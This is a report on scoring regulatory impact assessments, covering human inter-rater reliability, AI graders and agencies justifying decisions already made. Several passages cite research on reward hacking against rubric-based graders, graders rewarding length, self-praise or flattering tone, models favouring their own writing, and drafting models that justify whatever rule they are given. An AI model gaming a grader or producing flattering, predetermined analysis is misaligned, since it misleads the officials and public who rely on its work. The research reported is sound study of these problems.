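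Some critics object to applying cost-benefit analysis to tax rules at all, because it treats tax revenue as a transfer from one group to another and so leaves it out of net benefits. Dooling and Hickman reply that many tax rules are meant to change behaviour, for example by encouraging people to adopt children or install solar panels, and that these effects are worth analysing separately. They have so far published a method but no scores. Their adjustments to the Report Card seem reasonable, but scores from the modified version are not directly comparable with those of Ellig's 130 rules.

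For most other AI-drafted rules in the United States, the six-criterion Report Card is the best starting point. Its criteria come from Executive Order 12866 and the 2003 version of Circular A-4, both of which are in force. A grader can run a checklist first, because it takes little time and a draft that fails it probably needs rewriting. It also makes sense to borrow the British rule that an assessment fails if any part is inadequate. Without that rule, a draft with no evidence of a problem could score 0 for that criterion and 4 for each of the others, and its total would still be above the average for human-written rules.

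## Scoring a document with human and AI graders

A score on the Report Card's 0 to 5 scale is a judgement, so it depends partly on the grader. Anyone who reads that a draft earned 12 out of 20 needs to know what a second grader would have given it. The Mercatus Center published unusually detailed figures on this for human graders. The evidence on AI graders (language models that apply a scorecard to a text) comes mostly from medical answers, legal writing and other texts that only partly resemble an impact assessment.

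### How two people score a rule

The Mercatus Center's *Inter-Rater Reliability of the Regulatory Report Card* explains how the centre trained its graders and scored rules. All the graders first scored several of the same proposed rules, compared results and discussed major differences until everyone understood the standards. They also received written guidelines on what usually justifies each score. Then two graders scored each rule on every criterion, noted their reasons, and discussed their differences until they agreed on a single score.

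The centre kept the pre-discussion scores for 111 rules. With 12 criteria per rule, that makes 1,332 pairs of scores. This table gives the percentage of pairs with each combination of scores, rounded to one decimal place. The rows are the first grader's scores and the columns are the second grader's.

| First grader | Second: 0 | Second: 1 | Second: 2 | Second: 3 | Second: 4 | Second: 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
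| **0** | 6.8% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 14.6% |
| **1** | 3.5% | 8.6% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 18.6% |
| **2** | 2.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 4.6% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 21.6% |
| **3** | 0.8% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 8.6% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 21.4% |
| **4** | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 16.4% |
| **5** | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| **All** | 13.6% | 22.4% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 17.8% | 6.2% | 100% |

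The graders gave the same score in 521 pairs, or 39%. They were one point apart in another 39%, two points apart in 15%, and further apart in 7%. In four pairs, one grader gave a 0 and the other gave a 5.

### Allowing for chance

Two people who scored at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of pairs that agree and pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here pₒ is 521/1,332, or 0.391. To find pₑ, start with the zeros. The first grader gave a 0 in 14.6% of pairs and the second in 13.6%, so both would give a 0 by chance in 2.0% of pairs. Adding the same product for the other five scores brings pₑ to 0.181, so

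κ = (0.391 − 0.181) / (1 − 0.181) = 0.26

The Mercatus Center reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.4506. It doesn't specify which version it used, but the number matches linearly weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The two scores were 0.923 points apart on average and would have been 1.681 points apart by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.923/1.681, or 0.451. Another version, which squares each gap before averaging so that large disagreements count most, gives 0.59 for the same table.

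Weighting makes sense on an ordered scale, because a 3 and a 4 are closer than a 0 and a 5. But readers can't compare two kappas without knowing how each was weighted. By the rule of thumb the centre cites, a kappa of 0.45 is moderate agreement, while 0.26 would be only fair.

The centre also reports a kappa of 1 after the discussions, but the graders kept talking until they agreed, so this figure is not evidence of reliability. It would have been the same if the junior grader had deferred every time. Discussion may well improve the scores, such as when one grader points out a passage that the other missed. But a second pair would have to grade the same rules and reach its own consensus to show that the final scores are reliable.

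The project used more than 20 graders in rotating pairs, some with two senior scholars and some with one senior scholar and a research assistant. Ellig checked whether the type of pair affected the scores and found no significant difference. That suggests seniority did not raise or lower scores on average, but two pairs could still disagree about a particular rule.

Graders' disagreements on individual criteria partly cancel out when the scores are added up. If the disagreements were unrelated across the four analysis criteria, two graders' totals out of 20 would typically differ by about 2.3 points, and by more if one grader was harsher throughout. By comparison, the totals for two rules picked at random from Ellig's 130 would typically differ by about 4 points. So a two-point lead for one draft over another could easily come from the choice of grader.

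### Where the graders disagreed most

Agreement varied a good deal between criteria. The table shows six of the 12, with linearly weighted kappas worked out from the centre's counts.

| Criterion | Same score | More than two points apart | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | 45% | 0% | 0.54 |
| Costs and benefits | 39% | 0% | 0.41 |
| The problem behind the rule | 36% | 7% | 0.40 |
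| Ease of finding the documents | 45% | 12% | 0.33 |
| Use of the analysis | 31% | 13% | 0.30 |
| Attention to net benefits | 27% | 13% | 0.30 |

The two lowest criteria concern how the agency used its analysis. A grader has to infer from the agency's wording how the analysis affected a decision, and many agencies say little about it, so one person's score on these criteria is weak evidence.

On finding the documents, the graders gave identical scores as often as they did on alternatives, but their disagreements were much larger. This result is more surprising, since the task sounds mechanical. For four rules the first grader gave a 0 and the second a 4, perhaps because one of them failed to find a file. The problem shows up in the weighted kappa, which accounts for the size of disagreements, but not in the share of identical scores.

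### AI graders on yes/no criteria

The simplest job for an AI grader is to decide whether a text meets a criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on this task, using a small model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, each with its own list of criteria. The benchmark was the majority vote of a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The last two columns give the share of all judgements in which the grader gave credit that the panel refused.

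| AI grader | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | Wrong credit, medical | Wrong credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

Nearly all the errors of the weakest grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, were too lenient. On the medical answers, it gave credit that the panel refused in 37% of its judgements and withheld credit that the panel gave in 1%. A department that chose such a grader to save money would get inflated scores. Nobody had written these texts to please the grader, and the errors can grow when a model trains on the grader's scores.

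Models that agree with each other may still disagree with people, so Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the panel's three models with human experts on about 3,200 pass/fail judgements in each field. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight so that a grader can't do well by passing everything. These scores can't be compared with percentages of agreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel.

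Mahmoud and colleagues place the panel's result within the range of agreement between human graders found in other studies. A good AI grader is therefore probably about as reliable as a second expert on criteria of this kind. The human comparison used different criteria and answers from older models, so it supports the panel's general competence but not the exact figures in the table.

### AI graders on a scale

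Most Report Card criteria concern how well an agency did something, which is harder to judge than whether it did it at all. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested a fairly similar kind of judgment in *AIReg-Bench*. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, some of which broke the European Union's AI Act. Three legal experts rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply, and ten language models did the same.

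Kappa between the models and the experts' median score ranged from 0.62 for o3 mini to 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came within a point of the experts on all but seven excerpts. This version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the scores, and the Report Card's human graders reached 0.59 on the same measure. The median of three experts is a steadier target than one person's score, and each excerpt was short and dealt with a single article of the Act, so the higher kappas don't establish that the models are better graders.

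The experts agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.65 on a related measure called Krippendorff's alpha. One expert gave an excerpt about credit scoring a 1, while the other two each gave it a 5. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one generally harsh and one generally lenient, and alpha rises to 0.79 without them. An AI grader's agreement with the experts therefore depends partly on which experts set the standard.

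British university departments write a document that more closely resembles an impact assessment. For a national research review, each department describes its research environment using both argument and data, and official expert panels score the statement. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini score these statements in 34 subject areas. Its scores correlated with the experts' at above 0.7 in 14 areas and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. The researchers judged even the strong correlations unlikely to justify replacing the experts with ChatGPT.

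Correlation can also overstate a grader's accuracy, since a grader that scores every document one point too high can still correlate perfectly with the experts. Nor does correlation show how the grader reached its scores. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) raises the possibility that models "guess scores without evaluating articles". A model grading impact assessments might similarly respond to polish or the agency's reputation. The paper also notes that averaging several runs often improves the match with experts, though averaging won't remove an error that every run shares.

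Detailed criteria seem to help AI graders agree with human ones. *PolicyLLM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the scores that an AI grader and doctoral candidates in public policy gave to the same answers to policy questions. The AI's score was within one point of theirs in 94% of cases. *PolicyLLM* attributes this agreement to a scoring guide that listed specific points from a reference answer for the model to look for. No reference answer exists for a new rule, so this result probably overstates how well the method would work on an impact assessment.

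*LP-Eval* (2026) tested AI graders on short statements of legal principle. Two of the three models gave every statement full marks, which made their scores useless. The third, GPT-OSS, agreed with the two experts nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.91 and 0.93, against 0.94, on a chance-corrected measure). Its agreement fell to 0.85 when it gave an overall score without working through the criteria. Even with the criteria, its scores did not show a difference the experts found between statements from well-established cases and those from recent ones.

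### Known biases

Leniency is the best documented bias in these tests. In Marino and colleagues' comparison, o3 mini scored above the experts' median on 54% of excerpts and below it on 2%. GPT-4o was also lenient, but GPT-5 was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly harsh. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but did worse on their three other measures, so stern instructions are a poor substitute for a better grader.

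GPT-4o showed the same tendency on longer legal reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and GPT-4o graded their answers after being given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. Its scores were uniformly higher than the examining committee's. GPT-4o praised the answers' use of legal provisions and logical flow, while the committee found numerous legal and logical weaknesses. This is some evidence that a confident, well-organised style can earn higher marks than the reasoning deserves, although the exam did not test style separately.

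In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) list length, self-praise and a flattering tone among the things AI graders have rewarded in earlier work. In their own experiments, they deliberately planted such preferences in a grader, so their results don't show how common the preferences are. Length can also count against a text, as it apparently did in the automatic grading of the British impact assessment chatbot.

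Vague criteria leave more room for these biases. In an example from *PReMISE* (2026), a grader that looks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days. For an impact assessment, the criterion "costs are well supported" has the same weakness. "Each cost figure appears in the source cited for it" is better, if the grader has the source.

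A model may also favour its own writing, which matters if an agency uses one model both to draft an assessment and to grade it. The best-known evidence is a 2024 paper by Panickssery and others, cited by Wang and colleagues, which found that models rated their own summaries of news articles above those of other writers even when people saw no difference in quality. It is unclear how strong the effect is in current models or on regulatory text. Using a grader from a different company is an easy precaution. Mahmoud and colleagues drew their panel from three companies to avoid depending on any one grader.

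Changing the grader can change the result. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that commercial models scored policies differently even with identical instructions, and that some put heavy weight on a single aspect of a policy. So an AI score means little without the model's name and version.

### AI-assisted coding of regulatory documents

Researchers already use language models to code regulatory documents, which means sorting passages into categories for counting. Coding is a narrower task than grading, but regulatory documents resemble impact assessments much more than medical answers do.

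*AI as a Research Assistant for Regulatory Studies* (Thevenard, 2026) describes coding 5,814 public comments to Brazil's telecommunications regulator. Reading about 80% of the material by hand took more than 40 days. With a language model, writing the scripts, coding every comment and auditing the results took a week. In one step, the model looked for signs that a commenter listed as an individual represented an organisation. It had to quote the evidence and keep the existing label if the text was unclear. After checking the model's proposals, Thevenard reclassified 1,741 of 4,795 comments.

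A grader could use the same rule and give credit on a criterion only after quoting the passage that earns it. A person can then check each score in seconds, but can't tell from the quotation what the assessment left out. Thevenard also audited random samples and revised the instructions where disagreements revealed an ambiguity, but gives no agreement rate.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) is a far larger study, covering 42.3 million comments on US rules. Its models extracted individual requirements from the rules and claims from the comments, then matched the two. People checked 50 labels from each of 11 steps and found 95% of them correct. Two blind checks gave lower figures. The model and the human agreed on 87% of 52 pairs of claims, with a kappa of 0.80, and people confirmed 80% of the model's 70 decisions about whether an agency had adopted a commenter's wording. A smaller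 model that screened for likely matches did well for the Federal Aviation Administration but very badly for six agencies with few test examples.

High agreement rates in this field need a close look. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's answers to an international survey on innovation policy overlapped with national experts' answers in 84% to 95% of cases. But a case counted as an overlap if the two shared at least one label, and GPT-4o used many more labels than the experts did. For types of policy instrument, it used 2,336 and they used 1,281. When GPT-4o described a policy's objectives in its own words, about 36% of its answers had no overlap with the experts'. Agreement was best on clearly defined labels, such as tax relief for research, and worst on broad ones.

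*Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) used GPT-5 to find the obligations in EPA rules and match comments to them, but did not test whether a different model would give the same labels. *RegExtract* (2026) used models to extract facts from regulations on a group of industrial chemicals and found that no single model or prompt was best for every type of fact.

Finding faults in a rule is harder still, and it is closer to what a grader does. When Spangher and colleagues asked models how a proposed rule should change, only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched anything in the real comments. An unmatched point may still be a good one, but the models' criticism was generally broader than the public's, with fewer citations and specifics. Most of the models also agreed with government commenters most often and with labour unions least often. An AI grader with the same leaning might score the agency's own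 account of its rule too generously.

### The missing test on impact assessments

No published study appears to have compared a language model's scores for impact assessments with experts' scores. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) says that research on regulation by computer still needs shared tests and collections of expert-annotated text.

The closest example is a trial at Britain's oversight body, the Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which wrote a long prompt for drafting its opinions on impact assessments with AI in the house style. The right severity was hard to set because a critical setting produced objections to everything, a lenient one missed real gaps, and the right level changed with the quality of the assessment. The committee found that AI can check whether a department followed the Treasury's official guidance on appraisal, but not whether the assumptions behind a cost-benefit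 analysis are defensible. It gave no accuracy figures. It has considered training a system on its past opinions, but is unsure whether this would make the analysis more rigorous or only make the system better at imitating those opinions.

A proper test would need documents of varied quality. The departments' first drafts would be better for this than the final versions, since about 30% of the first drafts did not earn a green rating from the Regulatory Policy Committee. Only 6 of 122 final assessments were rated red, so a program that always answered "green" would agree with the committee's final ratings 95% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

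The Report Card would be the easiest place to start, because its scores and notes for 130 rules are already online. However, those scores may be in a model's training data, and because they are consensus scores, they don't show how much the two graders differed on each rule. Recent assessments would be safer, with at least two trained experts, and preferably three, scoring each one independently. The experts' agreement with each other would set the standard for the AI grader. The results should include the type of kappa used and the AI grader's average leniency on each criterion.

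The documents should be complete, because graders can find some errors only by comparing chapters. They should include both human and AI drafts, with authorship hidden, and one of the graders should be the model that wrote the AI drafts. The researchers should also plant errors in some copies, such as the overvalued derailments in the freight train example. An AI grader that gave a flawed copy and a corrected one the same score would be measuring how complete the assessment looked, even if its kappa were high.

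## Checking whether the analysis shaped the rule

A grader can score an assessment accurately without knowing whether anyone at the agency used it. In the freight train example, analysts might compare three kinds of brakes with a lower speed limit, document every figure, and earn 18 points out of 20. But if the transport secretary had promised the brakes a year earlier and had no intention of reconsidering, the assessment was box-ticking, meaning it met the requirement but did not inform the decision.

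An assessment informs a decision only if a different finding could have led to a different rule. If it couldn't have, a good score shows that the agency can write a good assessment but adds little to the case for the rule. An assessment done as a formality can still have correct figures, and the rule can still be good, since the secretary may have guessed right.

### Why the decision often comes first

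Harrington, Heinzerling and Morgenstern (2009), in *Reforming Regulatory Impact Analysis*, brought together supporters and critics of cost-benefit analysis to examine three of the EPA's assessments. They found that the agency typically settled the main elements of a rule early, sometimes through decisions by mid-ranking staff. Other staff then began work on monitoring, data collection and enforcement for that design. If the analysis later favoured a different option, the agency faced strong internal pressure not to change the design. Senior officials were supposed to see the draft analysis three weeks before the agency's final review, but staff reportedly often missed even that deadline. Harrington and colleagues recommended a preliminary version with rough costs and benefits for every option at least six months before the review.

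Politicians have sometimes chosen an option before the analysis starts. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Impact Assessments* (2020) draws on more than 2,600 British assessments that the committee had reviewed over ten years. It warns that a department may favour an option because a minister specified it or the governing party promised it in an election manifesto, and may then never collect data on the others. Ministers also sometimes need legislation so quickly that analysts have to rely on whatever evidence is available. The committee's own scrutiny often came too late to help. Since 2018, departments had not been required to submit the assessment they write before public consultation, which is the one that tests the list of options. The committee wanted that submission made compulsory again.

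In the United States, Congress can require an agency to issue a rule whatever the agency's analysis finds. An amendment to the 2008 Farm Bill, adopted without a committee hearing or any scientific finding, ordered the Department of Agriculture to inspect catfish processing plants. As Ellig recounts, the department's own risk assessment found only one salmonella outbreak in 20 years that catfish might have caused. Its analysts nevertheless estimated that inspection would prevent more salmonella illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish, because they assumed that salmonella was as common in catfish as in chicken. The department had to issue some rule, but an honest estimate would still have been useful to Congress, where the Senate voted in 2016 to cancel the rule.

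The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who contributed a chapter to Harrington and colleagues' book, suggests that assessments serve mainly to support agencies in litigation. An agency that expects a lawsuit has a reason to leave out any option that might look better than its own. Harrington and colleagues point out that if an agency analyses only one option, it never has to explain why it rejected a more efficient one.

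### Two rules on power plants

Wagner's chapter is about the Clean Air Interstate Rule of 2005, which required power plants in the eastern United States to cut sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions by 60% to 70%. According to Keohane, who wrote another chapter on the same rule, the EPA projected costs of billions of dollars a year and benefits of nearly $100 billion. An assessment like this would do well on most checklists. But the EPA compared its proposal only with the regulations already in force. That comparison shows that the rule was much better than doing nothing, which few people would have doubted given such large benefits. It can't show whether deeper or faster cuts would have been better, which was the choice the agency had to make.

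Wagner concludes that the analysis did more to promote the EPA's decision than to scrutinise it. Keohane is less critical and accepts that an assessment can inform the public about the consequences of a decision made on other grounds. On either view, the analysis did little to help the EPA choose. One case can't show how common this is, and the editors picked assessments of important and disputed rules.

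The EPA's mercury rule from the same period is a clearer example of a decision that came before the analysis. Agency analysts had been working on a standard that would have cut mercury from power plants by nearly 90% by 2007. Top managers told them to stop and work instead on a trading scheme that would not achieve its 70% cut until nearly 2030. Harrington and colleagues take no position on which was better, since the abandoned standard would also have cost much more, but they object that the EPA's published documents did not reveal how wide the choice had been. A grader working only from those documents would have had no reason to mark the agency down for the missing option.

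### How often agencies say they used the analysis

The Report Card's graders scored the agency's own account of how it used the analysis, because nobody can observe what an official would have decided without it. Ellig reports that agencies gave a reasonably thorough explanation of how some part of the analysis affected major decisions for 29 of the 130 rules. For 77 rules, or 59%, he found no explanation. For 71 rules, the agency neither showed that it had chosen the option with the largest net benefits nor explained why it had chosen another.

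"No explanation" is a little too strong. Ellig's text defines it as a score of 0 or 1, but his chart labels it 0 to 2. The chart is probably right. In *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, Carrigan, Ellig and Xie (2024) counted 53 rules with a score of 3 or more among the 126 that agencies finalised, and subtracting 77 from 130 also gives 53. For some of the 77 rules, the agency may therefore have mentioned the analysis without explaining what difference it made.

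The scores also depend on agencies being candid. An agency can claim to have used an analysis that it ignored, because the claim may help get the rule past the White House. Ellig doubts that this distorts the results, since most agencies made no such claim. This limits the problem, but any of the 53 explanations could still be untrue. Agencies may also understate their use of analysis. Citing an analysis as a reason for the rule invites a court to examine it, so a cautious lawyer may prefer to say nothing.

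Carrigan and colleagues found that rules with an explanation had better analysis on average, with a mean score of 11.66 out of 20, compared with 9.95 for rules without one. The gap is statistically significant, but scores varied widely within both groups. If scores in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rule without an explanation would outscore a randomly chosen rule with one about a third of the time. The total analysis score is therefore a poor guide to whether the agency used the analysis, and a grader has to check that separately.

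Studies that test whether the analysis influenced the rule have mostly found little effect. Carrigan and colleagues cite a 2008 review by Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock, along with Wagner's chapter, among the many that reached this conclusion. They also report research on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods. When Congress relaxed the commission's duty to compare costs and benefits, the commission stopped doing the analysis because it thought it could then issue rules faster. An agency that relied on the analysis to choose between options would presumably have kept doing some of it.

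### Evidence that assessments do matter

Fritsch and colleagues rejected the idea that assessment is a mere formality mainly because the documents improved. Between 2005 and 2009, the share that put a money value on benefits rose from 34% to 60% in Britain and from 20% to 51% in the Commission, although the British figure fell to 52% in the first part of 2010. Several of the Commission's figures jumped in 2007, when its Impact Assessment Board, an internal body that reviewed drafts, began work. They think that officials learned from practice and that oversight probably helped, but they can't separate these effects from that of clearer guidance.

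This is good evidence of effort but weaker evidence of influence, because the scorecard recorded what the documents contained, and officials can work hard to justify a decision they have already made. The EPA's analysis of the Clean Air Interstate Rule was careful. Fritsch and colleagues knew of only two cases in which an assessment led the Commission to drop a proposal, and they did not expect to find many more. One was a 2010 plan for a label on mountain products.

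Analysis can also improve a rule without stopping it. Carrigan and colleagues cite four works, including Hahn and Tetlock's, that identify cases where analysis probably raised the benefits or lowered the costs of a major US regulation. Their review therefore suggests that analysis has changed some rules but has had little effect on most. Published assessments may also understate the influence of analysis. If an early estimate persuades officials to abandon a bad idea, there is usually no proposed rule for a researcher to find. Despite its complaints, the RPC credits compulsory assessments with adding an analytical element to policymaking, because departments know they will have to answer for them.

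Influence isn't always a sign of good analysis, either. The political scientist Claudio Radaelli, one of Fritsch's co-authors, has studied how governments use assessment for political ends. One is to win support, and in 2002 the Commission spoke of using assessments to "rally support" for its proposals, an approach it later gave up. Another is control, since whoever reviews the assessments gains some control over the departments that write them. According to Fritsch and colleagues' summary of his argument, oversight can become partisan under certain conditions, and more oversight then makes policy less evidence-based. Radaelli thinks this is more likely in North America than in Europe because of how presidential systems distribute power. He also found that departments learn from review. In the Commission, dealings between the central secretariat and the departments brought more points of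 view into proposals.

### Signs of box-ticking

A grader can look for signs that officials decided on the rule before the analysis, but can't know what they were thinking. Each sign in the table also has an innocent explanation, so finding one is a reason to ask the agency about it rather than to fail the draft.

| Sign | What to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Token alternatives | Whether the agency could really have chosen them, and whether it costed them as carefully as its own option | The statute leaves almost no choice |
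| Conclusions that never change | Whether new evidence altered any provision between the proposed and final versions | The first analysis was right |
| No stated use | Whether the agency links a particular finding to a particular provision | Lawyers advised it not to rely on the analysis |
| An earlier commitment | Whether a speech, manifesto or statute named the option before the analysis began | An unpublished analysis already supported it |

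Counting alternatives doesn't help much, because an agency can always add a few that nobody would choose. Harrington and colleagues decided against a minimum number for a similar reason and asked for "meaningful" alternatives, by which they meant every option that is technically feasible and legally defensible. For the freight trains, two more types of brake would count for less than the speed limit, because the speed limit is a different way of solving the problem.

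A statement of how the analysis was used has to be specific, such as "The Department exempted trains that carry no chemicals, because fitting them would cost $50 million a year and prevent only $30 million of damage." A reader can check that sentence against the tables and see that a different result would have supported a different rule. "The Department considered the analysis in developing this rule" is too general, because it could be written about any rule.

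Comparing the proposed and final versions can be the most revealing check. Suppose a member of the public points out that the analysis of the proposed brake rule overvalued derailments, and the correction lowers the benefit from $125 million to $80 million, below the $90 million cost. If the final assessment then adds a $20 million benefit from "improved public confidence" and the rule stays the same, the agency was probably adjusting the analysis to fit the rule. The US final assessment deserves particular suspicion because an agency is more likely by that stage to be justifying a decision it has already made, which is partly why Ellig's team graded proposed rules.

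A change between versions doesn't prove that the analysis influenced the rule, though. If White House staff demand a weaker rule for political reasons, analysts may revise the figures afterwards to match. The grader needs to know whether the finding or the rule changed first, and can rarely tell from the published versions unless the agency also kept dated drafts.

### What changes when analysis is cheap

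The economist James Broughel argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that officials' incentives hold agencies back more than a lack of information does. If those incentives stay the same, he expects AI to produce "better-looking justifications rather than better decisions". He was replying in August 2026 to the law scholar Nick Caputo, who had argued that AI could make agencies better at gathering information, reasoning and remembering, and could make their work easier for outsiders to understand.

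Part of Broughel's argument concerns public comments on proposed rules. A detailed, expert comment used to take knowledge and often a lawyer's time, so an agency could assume that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. AI makes such a comment almost free, so agencies can no longer judge the sender by its polish. Broughel compares the result to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used car market, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a low price for all of them and drive away the owners of good cars. Agencies that can't tell which comments are informed may discount them all, and people with real knowledge will then stop writing. Fake comments were a problem even before modern language models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fabricated.

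Broughel doesn't apply this signalling argument to impact assessments, but much of it applies to them too. Consider a hypothetical set of 200 assessments, of which 100 rest on real analysis and 100 don't. When polished writing took a lot of work, perhaps 90 of the first group and 20 of the second would have looked thorough, so a thorough-looking assessment had an 82% chance (90 out of 110) of resting on real analysis. If AI makes all 200 look thorough, that chance drops to 50%, the same as for an assessment picked at random.

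The comparison has a limit, because a polished assessment was never good evidence that an agency had used its analysis. The assessment of the Clean Air Interstate Rule was expensive and detailed but considered no real alternative. The money did pay for time in which analysts might have found something inconvenient, and using a model to draft the document in minutes removes most of that time.

In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives but thinks AI might supply them, since Congress, the courts and the public could use the same technology to oversee agency decisions directly. He concedes that a more capable government may not be more accountable, that legal reform is probably necessary, and that it is still unclear whether anyone will use AI this way.

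Caputo's reply is most convincing when outsiders have something to check the document against. With the data and earlier drafts, a small advocacy group could use a model to rerun the agency's calculations or list every figure that changed between versions, which once took a team of economists. The reply is less convincing about motives. Broughel objects that Caputo assumes the reasoning an agency displays is the reasoning it actually used. If officials chose the rule in a meeting and left no record, better analysis of the published documents still won't reveal why they chose it.

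Faster analysis could also make assessments more influential, if agencies do it early. Lack of time is one of the main reasons findings arrive after the decision. With a model's help, analysts could produce rough comparisons of ten options in the first week, before anyone becomes attached to one. This would resemble the preliminary analysis Harrington and colleagues asked for. Ellig has similarly proposed that agencies seek public comment on an analysis of alternatives before they propose a rule. The estimates would be only as good as the data behind them, but officials would have them in time to act on them.

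### One instruction for the rule and the assessment

The risk that an impact assessment will only justify a rule after the fact is greatest when an official asks a model for both documents at once, as in "Draft a rule requiring new brakes on all freight trains, with an impact assessment." The instruction settles the decision before the model writes about the problem, the alternatives and the benefits, so no finding can change the rule.

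Human analysts who are brought in late can at least object. Managers chose the approach for the EPA's mercury rule in advance, but the agency's own analysis still showed costs greater than benefits. Analysts have professional standards and colleagues outside the agency, and some will refuse to produce the number a manager wants. A model might also produce an unfavourable result, but the person who typed the instruction can run it again until the result is favourable, and nobody else has to know. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, staff feared that the US transport department's plan would reduce their job to proofreading what the machine produced.

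A grader with access to the model can test for this by giving it the same data and asking for an assessment of a rival rule, such as brakes on chemical trains alone or no new brakes. If each assessment shows the largest net benefits for its own rule, the model is producing support for whatever rule it is given, and the original assessment is no evidence for the brakes. If the options rank in the same order each time, the ranking doesn't depend on which rule the model was asked to assess, though it may still depend on bad data.

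An agency can also start from a joint draft and do the analysis properly afterwards. Staff might replace the model's invented costs with real ones, find that the full rule's costs now exceed its benefits, and limit the rule to chemical trains. The analysis would then have shaped the rule, and the differences between the first draft and the published rule would be the evidence.

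## Checking the numbers and what was left unquantified

An assessment can shape a rule and still mislead the officials who rely on it, because some of its figures may be wrong and its total leaves out every effect that nobody put a price on. Readers can question a wrong figure, but they can easily miss an omission because the total looks complete.

Quantification bias is the tendency to count effects that have a price and ignore those that don't. Suppose the freight train assessment prices the brakes, the maintenance and the damage from derailments, and then mentions on page 60 that people living near the line would worry less about a spill. If the summary gives only the net benefit, a minister who reads it sees a total in which the reduced worry counts as zero, although nobody decided that it should.

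Agencies often leave costs or benefits unquantified. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, OMB reported in 2025 on 30 major rules it had reviewed in fiscal year 2023, excluding rules that only redistribute federal money. For 11 of them (36.7%), the issuing agency "did not quantify either costs or benefits". In the Report Card sample, Ellig found dollar figures for both benefits and costs in 82 of the 130 rules (63%), but judged many of those figures suspect or seriously incomplete.

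Agencies estimate total costs more often than total benefits. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) reports that of the 74 EPA assessments Hahn and Dudley checked, 65% gave a best estimate of total costs and only 22% gave one of total benefits. This is partly because a manufacturer can quote the cost of brakes, but the benefit of protection from a chemical spill has no market price. Agencies can still have evidence about benefits they haven't priced. *Unquantified Benefits* (2016) cites an eight-volume EPA study of mercury that described the emissions and their implications at length but gave no dollar figure for the benefits of reducing them.

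The bias therefore tends to count against protective rules and in favour of repealing them. But the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, whom the GW Regulatory Studies Center quotes, argue that missing figures may cause too much regulation as well as too little. An agency can claim that unpriced benefits justify an expensive rule without knowing whether those benefits exceed its costs. Some costs also go unquantified, such as the time senior managers spend on a new rule or the products a firm decides not to develop.

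Scorecards can make the bias worse by awarding points for monetised totals. Suppose two assessments of the brake rule have the same cost estimates. The first prices only the reduction in train delays, and gives a best estimate and a range for total costs, total benefits and net benefits. The second documents how many people a spill could poison but doesn't price the harm. On Hahn and Dudley's six-question index, the first scores six and the second scores two. This gives analysts a reason to price whatever is easy to price, and a language model will produce a price for everything if asked.

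### The dispute over "Grading the Government"

*Grading the Government*, a 2003 paper by the law professor Richard Parker, examined three studies that critics of regulation often cited. Parker called them regulatory scorecards, though they tallied the costs and benefits of rules rather than grading anyone's analysis. John Morrall, an economist at OMB, claimed that some rules cost up to $72 billion for each life they saved. Robert Hahn, who also started the checklist approach, claimed that over half of the major rules since 1981 failed a cost-benefit test. John Graham, who later ran OIRA, co-authored a study that attributed more than 60,000 deaths a year to irrational regulation.

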